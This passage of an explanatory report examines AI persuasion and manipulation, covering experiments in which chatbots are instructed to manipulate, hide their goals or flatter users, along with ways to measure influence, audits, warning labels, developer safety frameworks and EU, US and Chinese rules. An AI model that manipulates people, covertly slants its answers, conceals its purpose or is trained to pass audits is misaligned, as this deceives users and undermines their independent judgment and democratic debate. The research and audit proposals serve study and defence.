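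| Domain | Opinions, compared with the cards | Actions, compared with the cards | Did explicit manipulation work better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models strengthened and reversed more opinions | More people agreed to sign a petition, with no clear change in donations | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both models strengthened and reversed more opinions | More people staked their bonus, with no clear change in requests for an adviser | Only at strengthening opinions |
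| Health | The manipulative model reversed more opinions, and the other one strengthened fewer | No clear change | Yes, at reversing opinions |

To measure attempts at manipulation, the researchers had an AI judge look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. Despite this difference, the model instructed to manipulate was not detectably more persuasive on policy.

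Some of the tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Still, the number of manipulative tactics a model uses is a poor predictor of how many minds it will change, and vice versa.

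Results also varied by country, with those in India differing from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, Indian participants were more willing to act on the policy and health questions, although fewer strengthened their opinions. Nearly all the other evidence on AI persuasion comes from Western countries, so it may be a poor guide to how the same assistants affect people elsewhere.

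The design has two weaknesses as a measure of manipulation. First, the control group also read one-sided cards, so the comparison shows how much a conversation adds to the cards, not the full effect of the slant. The cards were especially persuasive in health, which may partly explain why the models looked weak there. Second, the 8.8% figure comes from a model with a hidden goal. It doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people when nobody has given it a goal, which may matter more for an assistant that a billion people use.

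A model's tendency to manipulate may also vary too much between situations to summarise in one figure. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a study by Zaman and others of six models in six settings, in which a model's rank for manipulation in one setting barely predicted its rank in another.

### Keeping the evidence up to date

Researchers usually combine experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. This works badly when the technology changes faster than studies appear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared families of models but had only five results for GPT-3 models, four for GPT-4 models and three for Claude 3 models. It found no reliable difference between the families, but with so few results, this is weak evidence that there was none.

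Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg have started an alternative, the AI Trials Observatory, and released its first version in November 2026. It is a systematic review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs, and they can update it as new trials come out. Velez and colleagues cite its estimate that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

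A review of this kind could show whether newer models have larger effects, and whether a striking early result holds up when others repeat the experiment. But any weaknesses the trials share, such as paying people to talk to a chatbot, would also affect the review. The three organisers run AI persuasion experiments themselves, so it would help if outsiders could check which trials they include and how they code them. A review of accuracy also will not cover questions with no right answer, such as whether to raise the minimum wage.

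### The persuasion rate

Experiments that guarantee exposure are hard to compare with real campaigns, which reach only some people. Economists deal with this using the persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already persuaded. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced it in 2007 to study Fox News, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of subjects as different as advertising and financial analysts' advice. The formula is

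persuasion rate = [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × [1 / (1 − y0)].

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants, eT and eC are the shares that receive the message, and y0 is the share that would have done it without any message.

Suppose a campaign picks half of a city's districts at random and invites everyone in them to discuss a ballot measure with its chatbot. In those districts, 25% of voters talk to the chatbot and 44% vote yes. In the others, 5% find the chatbot anyway and 40% vote yes. Nobody can observe y0 directly, so researchers often use the control group's result in its place, which here is 40%. The persuasion rate is then

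[(0.44 − 0.40) / (0.25 − 0.05)] × [1 / (1 − 0.40)] = 0.20 / 0.60 ≈ 33%.

The campaign gained only 4 points, but the chatbot won over about a third of the people it talked to who were not already going to vote yes. A rival campaign whose advert reached everyone and also gained 4 points would have a persuasion rate of under 7%. The first campaign needs to reach more people, whereas the rival already reaches everyone and needs a more persuasive message.

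The weak point of this measure is y0, the share of people who would have voted yes without the message. Jun and Lee show in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the usual measure often overstates the true rate. This can happen when the people who receive the message differ from everyone else. If only 20% of those who talked to the chatbot would have voted yes anyway, 80% of them were open to persuasion, and the rate is 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%. If the chatbot attracted mostly supporters, the usual measure would instead understate the rate. This matters a good deal for assistants, because people who choose to discuss politics with an AI are unlikely to be typical.

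### Attention share and control of the channel

A company's potential influence also depends on what else its users read. *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to elect someone they would reject if the reporting were unbiased. Prat's measure starts from the individual voter, whereas the usual measures of concentration treat newspapers, television and the internet as separate markets.

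The calculation needs a survey of which sources each person follows. Kennedy and Prat (2019) arrange the answers in a grid, with a row for each person, a column for each source, and a 1 wherever someone follows a source. A person who follows four sources gives each of them a quarter of their attention. Averaging over everyone, including people who don't follow the source at all, gives its attention share, a. In the simplest version of the model, the source's maximum power is proportional to

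a / (1 − a).

Suppose, for example, that each voter takes in one news item, and that with honest reporting 60% would vote for candidate A and 40% for B, a gap of 20 points. Now a biased source with an attention share of one sixth tells its whole audience to vote for B, and they all believe it. A keeps 60% of the remaining five sixths, which is exactly half of the vote. The source has closed a 20-point gap, which matches the formula's result of (1/6) / (5/6) = 20%.

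Prat deliberately assumes a worst case, in which the owner cares only about winning the election, the audience doesn't see through the bias, and nobody switches to another source. Under those assumptions, Prat calculates that News Corp, then the most powerful media company in the US, could have overturned a 22-point lead in 2012. Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes* explains the other extreme, in which every voter is too sophisticated to be swayed and the company has no actual power.

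The same method can give a ceiling for an AI assistant. A national survey cited in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots for information about the 2024 election in the week before the vote. The other inputs in the table are illustrative, and the first row is calculated as if all those voters used the same assistant.

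| Scenario | Attention share | Largest lead the company could overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 13% of voters use the assistant, alongside three other sources | 0.13 × 1/4 = 3.3% | 3.4 points |
| 60% use it, alongside one other source | 0.60 × 1/2 = 30% | 43 points |
| The same, but only 9% of voters would believe biased answers | 0.30 × 0.09 = 2.7% | 2.8 points |

Prat arrived at the 9% by trying to make the model more realistic, using earlier estimates of how much Fox News and newspapers changed votes. This adjustment lowers the ceiling so much that the method is much better at ranking companies than at predicting what any of them could do. The first two rows still show that an assistant gains potential power when more people use it, and gains more when those people stop reading anything else.

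Assistants don't fit the method perfectly. Someone may use ChatGPT every day and never ask it about politics, so the survey has to ask where people get political information, not which apps they use. An assistant that summarises a newspaper also selects which parts the user sees, and a survey that records only the newspaper as the source would miss this. One company's model may also run inside many other businesses' products. Prat adds up attention by owner, and for AI that should mean adding up attention across all the products that depend on the same model.

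The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* proposes attention share as a test for media mergers. Regulators could use the same test if an AI company wanted to buy a news organisation or a rival assistant.

### Why small effects are hard to see

An influence on belief can be large enough to decide a close election and still be too small for most experiments to detect. Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant has raised support for a policy from 50% to 51%. By convention, they want an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real, and no more than a 5% chance of announcing one if there is none. The number of people they need in each group is about

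n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where p is the starting level of support and d is the change. The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. This gives

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000.

The study needs 78,000 people in all. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many. For comparison, 2,566 people answered the final survey in the eight-week test of stealth persuasion. Given its margin of error on support for a basic income, that test could reliably detect a shift of about 4 points, but not the 1 point it estimated.

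Low exposure greatly increases the sample size a study needs. If a chatbot shifts the views of the people who use it by 10 points, but only a tenth of the treatment group uses it, the group's average shifts by 1 point and the study needs 39,000 people per group to detect the change. If everyone in the treatment group used it, about 400 per group would be enough.

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by asking the same people before and after, because someone's earlier answer predicts much of their later one. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the study needs only 36% as many people, or about 14,000 per group. Finer answer scales and several related questions also help, which is how the eight-week study could detect a tiny shift on its three-question index.

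An AI company could give two versions of an assistant to a million users each and detect effects on belief too small for any university to afford to look for. The companies that stand to gain the most from these small effects may therefore have the best evidence about them.

### What a standing system would need

The easiest place for outsiders to start is with the assistants' default answers, because anyone can ask an assistant a question. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up somewhere in what a chatbot says. A company that tried to push its users to the left or right in general would have to change its answers on many subjects, which gives auditors more chances to notice.

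NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) is the nearest thing to an ongoing audit. In January 2026 it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. Ten claims are too few to tell whether a particular chatbot has really changed since the previous quarter. The test would also miss a chatbot that is heavily slanted but repeats nothing false.

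A better audit would put several hundred questions to the consumer apps every week and record refusals separately. It would vary the wording and simulate users with different politics, since assistants answer different people differently. Auditors would publish some of the questions and keep others secret, so that a company couldn't simply train its model to pass. They would look mainly for sudden changes, because people can agree that an assistant has shifted without agreeing on what a neutral answer would be. Such an audit needs far fewer observations than a study of people. For example, auditors need about 700 replies from before a change and 700 from after it to detect that the share of replies in which an assistant takes a side has risen from 10% to 15%.

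Scripted questions still miss much of what real users ask. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by rerunning participants' old conversations with the persuasive instruction added, to see how often the assistant would have slipped in an argument. Auditors could do the same with conversations that volunteers donate, sending the same messages to each new version of a company's assistant and comparing the replies.

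Outsiders depend on the companies for data on how many people AI reaches. Anthropic has published the share of Claude conversations that concern elections, but that doesn't show how many people are involved. A more useful release would give, for each country and month, the number of people who asked about a given issue at least once, how long those conversations lasted, and how often the assistant took a position. Companies can produce totals like these without letting anyone read individual chats. The companies would all need to use the same categories, and an independent body should be able to check a sample.

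To connect assistants' answers to people's beliefs, researchers would need a panel, a large group of people who answer the same questions every month for years. Some members would also agree to share their conversations with assistants. If an audit found that one assistant had changed its answers on rent control, researchers could compare the change in its users' opinions with the change among users of other assistants over the same months. If support rose by 3 points in the first group and 2 in the second, the assistant might account for the extra point. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and detecting a 1-point difference again requires tens of thousands of people.

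Companies could make this comparison much stronger. A developer that releases an update to a randomly chosen tenth of its users first has already created a treatment group and a control group. If it told researchers which consenting panel members had received the update, the researchers could estimate its effect on belief without guessing why people chose one assistant over another.

The panel survey should also cover AI. Pew's regular question about concern and excitement is too broad to show whether people accept a particular developer's vision of the future. It would be better to ask people whether superintelligence should be built, who should control it, how soon they expect it, which companies they trust, and what they have recently seen or heard on the subject. Asking how much the issue matters to them would help to separate firm opinions from answers made up on the spot. A smaller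 panel of legislators and officials would also be useful, since some of the most expensive persuasion about AI seems to be aimed at them.

Researchers could put the same questions to the assistants in the weekly audits. If ChatGPT's answers became more favourable to OpenAI's proposals on regulation just as its users' opinions did, researchers could compare the two changes and when they happened, instead of relying mostly on suspicion as they do now.

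## What could limit hidden or unfair influence?

An audit might show that ChatGPT's answers on regulation had shifted towards OpenAI's proposals, but someone would still have to act on the finding. Users could discount what they read or switch to another assistant, OpenAI could retrain the model, or a regulator could fine the company. Most available remedies suit a campaign's chatbot, which has a sponsor and a purpose to disclose. They work less well for an ordinary assistant's default answers, and few address the debate about AI's own future.

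### Labels and warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that AI wrote a message, but this hardly affects how persuasive the message is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Over nine in ten of those given a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds.

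Labelling a chatbot as AI often gives people information they already have. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of those who saw no label still realised they were talking to an AI.

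A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. The chatbot moved this group only 6.3 points. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not measurably angrier. Some of the disclosure's effect may come from learning about the order to hide the goal. An honest campaign would have no such order to disclose, so disclosing its instructions might make it lose less of its persuasiveness.

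A general warning can make people harder for AI to persuade. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short notice that language models can have goals other than accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present one side selectively. The notice reduced the change in people's views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

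The warning may have removed an even larger share of the real persuasion. The chatbot nearly always argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people are asked the same question again. So some of the change among people who saw no warning was probably not persuasion.

Warnings do much less in other settings. They failed to protect people from biased writing assistants, and did not reliably stop a shopping chatbot from selling its sponsored books. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot had been instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but they stayed about as convinced that they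 were in the right and were no more willing to make amends.

One possible explanation for all these results is that people can prepare counterarguments when they expect an opponent, but have little reason to argue with a chatbot that agrees with them or with a sentence they have just accepted as their own. If so, warnings will protect people from campaigns much better than from the everyday flattery and slant of an assistant they like.

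### Do warnings also weaken accurate answers?

Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in generative AI. They estimated a drop of 0.8 points out of 100, and the data make a drop of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. That is reassuring, but people who still trust AI in general can reject a particular answer that is correct.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this more directly. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data and Sam Altman both leaned towards the opposing party. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to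 4, which was 28% less than the 1.20 drop among people who saw no warning. Of those who read the warning, 22% gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 34% of those who did not.

The facts about Altman were real. Democrats read that he gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he gave $200,000 to help re-elect Biden. These facts may have added little, because the warning about training data cut persuasion by 23% on its own. So a politician could probably make supporters resist accurate corrections just by telling them that the model leans the other way. General trust in AI, as Orchinik and Rand measured it, fell by only 0.10 SD among people who read both the warning and the facts about Altman, so a warning can block a good deal of accurate persuasion while barely lowering that trust.

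Another group read an even-handed notice saying that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts and that people should treat them as tools rather than final authorities. The notice had no detectable effect on persuasion. A bland warning like this seems harmless but unlikely to offer much protection.

Which AI system carries a warning matters as much as the warning's wording. Suppose an ordinary assistant disagrees with 100 users and is right 90 times, and users accept its view 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. It corrects 54 people and misleads 6. A warning that halved both numbers would prevent 3 people from being misled but leave 27 more uncorrected. The same warning would make much more sense on a campaign's chatbot, which argues for one side whatever the evidence.

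### What developers have promised

Developers could limit this influence by changing how their models behave. Even an instruction to be accurate makes a model worse at promoting falsehoods. The leading companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, but they have wavered on whether to include persuasion.

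OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework, in December 2023, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). To stay in the framework, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which test persuasion had failed. The last seems most likely, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back, although nobody can rerun an election after discovering that voters were deceived.

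OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks the company was researching. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best things about the first framework, since other labs' frameworks left it out.

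OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws in Europe and California. But it calls its approach "exploratory" and has defined no levels of danger for manipulation, though it has defined three for cyberattacks. Its reason is that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence operations than testing a model beforehand. That is sensible for influence operations, because the same paragraph can be harmless on a candidate's website and deceptive when posted by 200 fake voters. However, monitoring customers doesn't address any slant in OpenAI's own default answers.

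In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the reasons were about hacking, after one model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks and another broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, because these harms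 would unfold slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI may have dropped the category for a similar reason.

Google also calls its threshold exploratory and does not quantify "substantially". A 13-point shift in a survey would presumably not count as severe harm, but it is hard to say what would. When Google judges whether a risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, which could let the least careful company set the standard. A review on Substack, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

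Google's threshold covers misuse by outsiders who get hold of a powerful model, so a company that quietly biased its own assistant would not trigger it.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. All of these conditions have to hold:

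- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a harmful way.

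A chatbot that tricked pensioners out of their savings would meet all four conditions. Political persuasion is less likely to meet them all. The assistant in the eight-week experiment concealed its purpose, but its effect was probably too small to count as material distortion. A chatbot that won a vote with invented statistics might meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, significant harm, because the Act's preamble describes such harm mainly in terms of health and money. These limits are partly deliberate, since a broader ban could cover ordinary advertising.

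The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Meta refused to sign the code, but OpenAI follows it, so under European rules OpenAI again has to assess a risk it had decided not to track. The rules have not yet produced a way to measure that risk.

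Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that this kind of disclosure had no meaningful effect on persuasion. They think a better model is the EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025. It requires political adverts to name their sponsors and, when an advertiser uses personal data to choose the audience, to explain how. The regulation does not cover chatbots, but if the EU extended the idea to them, a party's chatbot would have to disclose who was paying for it and what it was meant to achieve.

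Such rules can also discourage legitimate persuasion. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU when the regulation took effect, saying it was unworkable. Disclosure also hurts the sponsor. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. A health ministry that disclosed its use of a chatbot to promote vaccination might lose some goodwill as well as half of the chatbot's persuasive effect.

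### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general federal law on AI manipulation. Stanford HAI notes that two bills introduced in Congress in 2023 to require AI labels did not pass. State laws cover specific dangers, and China's rules go much further.

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2019) | Forbids deceiving people with a bot that hides its artificial identity, to influence a sale or a vote | A chatbot that admits to being AI can persuade as hard as it likes |
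| California's companion chatbot law (2026) | Requires disclosure where users might mistake the bot for a person, and protocols on suicide | Political opinions |
| California's frontier AI law (2026) | Makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks | Harms short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Texas's AI governance law (2026) | Forbids AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Lawful persuasion of any kind |
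| China's algorithm rules (2022) | Forbid rigging rankings and trending lists to influence public opinion, and let users switch off personalised recommendations | The state's own influence |
| China's labelling rules (2025) | Require visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content | Persuasion that works despite the label |

In December 2025 China's internet regulator also published draft rules that would forbid emotional manipulation by chatbots that imitate human companions. On paper, Chinese users are protected from companies in some ways that most Americans are not. But the 2022 rules that forbid companies from steering public opinion also require them to promote mainstream values and spread "positive energy".

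### Published prompts and outside audits

Publishing an assistant's system prompt is easy for a company and lets outsiders look for political instructions. xAI began publishing Grok's after the South Africa incident. This did not prevent Grok from posting antisemitic material two months later, but it helped explain the failure, because readers could see the line about "politically incorrect" claims in the prompt and could watch xAI delete it.

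Outsiders cannot detect slant that comes from training by reading a chatbot's published prompt, and they cannot tell whether the published version is the one in use. An auditor with access to the company's systems could check both, as well as the history of changes. Businesses that build products on someone else's model often treat their prompts as trade secrets, so a general requirement to publish them would meet resistance. A narrower rule could require political campaigns to file their chatbots' prompts in a public archive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and auditable because a campaign could otherwise lie about its purpose.

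Audits are among the few remedies that directly address default answers. Their main weakness is that auditors may lack independence. A company that chooses and pays its auditor, and can veto publication, will probably get lenient reports. Regular tests by several groups with different politics would be harder for any one interest to control.

Neither remedy does much about the campaign over AI's future, because people wrote and paid for most of it in ordinary ways. Requiring disclosure of who paid would help more, and would not need any new theory of AI manipulation. Public First Action and Build American AI can both keep their donors secret, and federal election rules do not generally require influencers to disclose when they are paid for a political post.

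### Switching between assistants

Competition might discipline companies without a regulator. Velez and colleagues think overt persuasion would be more likely to provoke a backlash from customers, but a backlash only threatens a company if its customers can leave. Someone who leaves an assistant after three years would lose what it has learned about them. European law gives people a right to a portable copy of the data they have provided, but that right does not clearly cover what a company has inferred from it.

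Prat's worst-case formula shows how much competition could matter. A company with 30% of voters' attention could overturn a lead of 43 points. If three independent companies each had 10%, none could overturn more than

0.10 / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 11 points.

But if all three wanted the same outcome, the figure would be 43 again. So competition protects reasonably well against one owner's politics, but only weakly on questions where the owners' interests may coincide, such as how strictly to regulate AI.

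Customers may also choose an assistant for its slant. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them to ones that push back. If switching were effortless, some conservatives would move to a conservative assistant and some liberals to a liberal one. They would have escaped unwanted influence but might hear fewer good objections than before.

### Who would police the influence?

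Any body with the power to stop unfair influence must also decide what is unfair, and that decision gives it influence of its own. China's regulator is an extreme example. The risk exists in democracies too, as the Trump administration already treats some ideas about diversity as a defect in the models it buys. An official who could fine a company for manipulating voters would be tempted to find manipulation mostly in answers that hurt the governing party. Vague terms such as "appreciably impairing" would make this easier, and a company worried about being fined might slant its answers in advance.

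In the United States, the First Amendment blocks much of what such an official might try. It protects a great deal of misleading political speech, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In an early ruling the same year, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, another federal judge declined to hold that it does. But a campaign that writes a chatbot's instructions is plainly trying to speak, and voters have an interest in hearing what it says.

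The best rules would govern conduct, so that officials could enforce them without judging anyone's opinions. Officials can check, for example, who paid for a chatbot, whether its published instructions are the real ones, and whether an advert carries a label. American courts have been more willing to uphold such rules than limits on speech itself. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that freed companies to spend on elections, the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold requirements to name an advert's sponsor. Governments could also be required to publish any demand they make about a model's political answers. Without rules, a few companies would still decide what a billion people's assistants say, and users would have no election or court in which to challenge those decisions.

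The reply has limits, because officials can enforce even a neutral rule selectively. That matters because, in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a short warning that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party made accurate answers less persuasive. A disclosure rule would therefore need the same wording for every company and campaign. Rules of this kind would also permit an assistant whose maker openly told it to favour one party. If millions of people chose that assistant, the only remedies would be rival assistants and other people's arguments.
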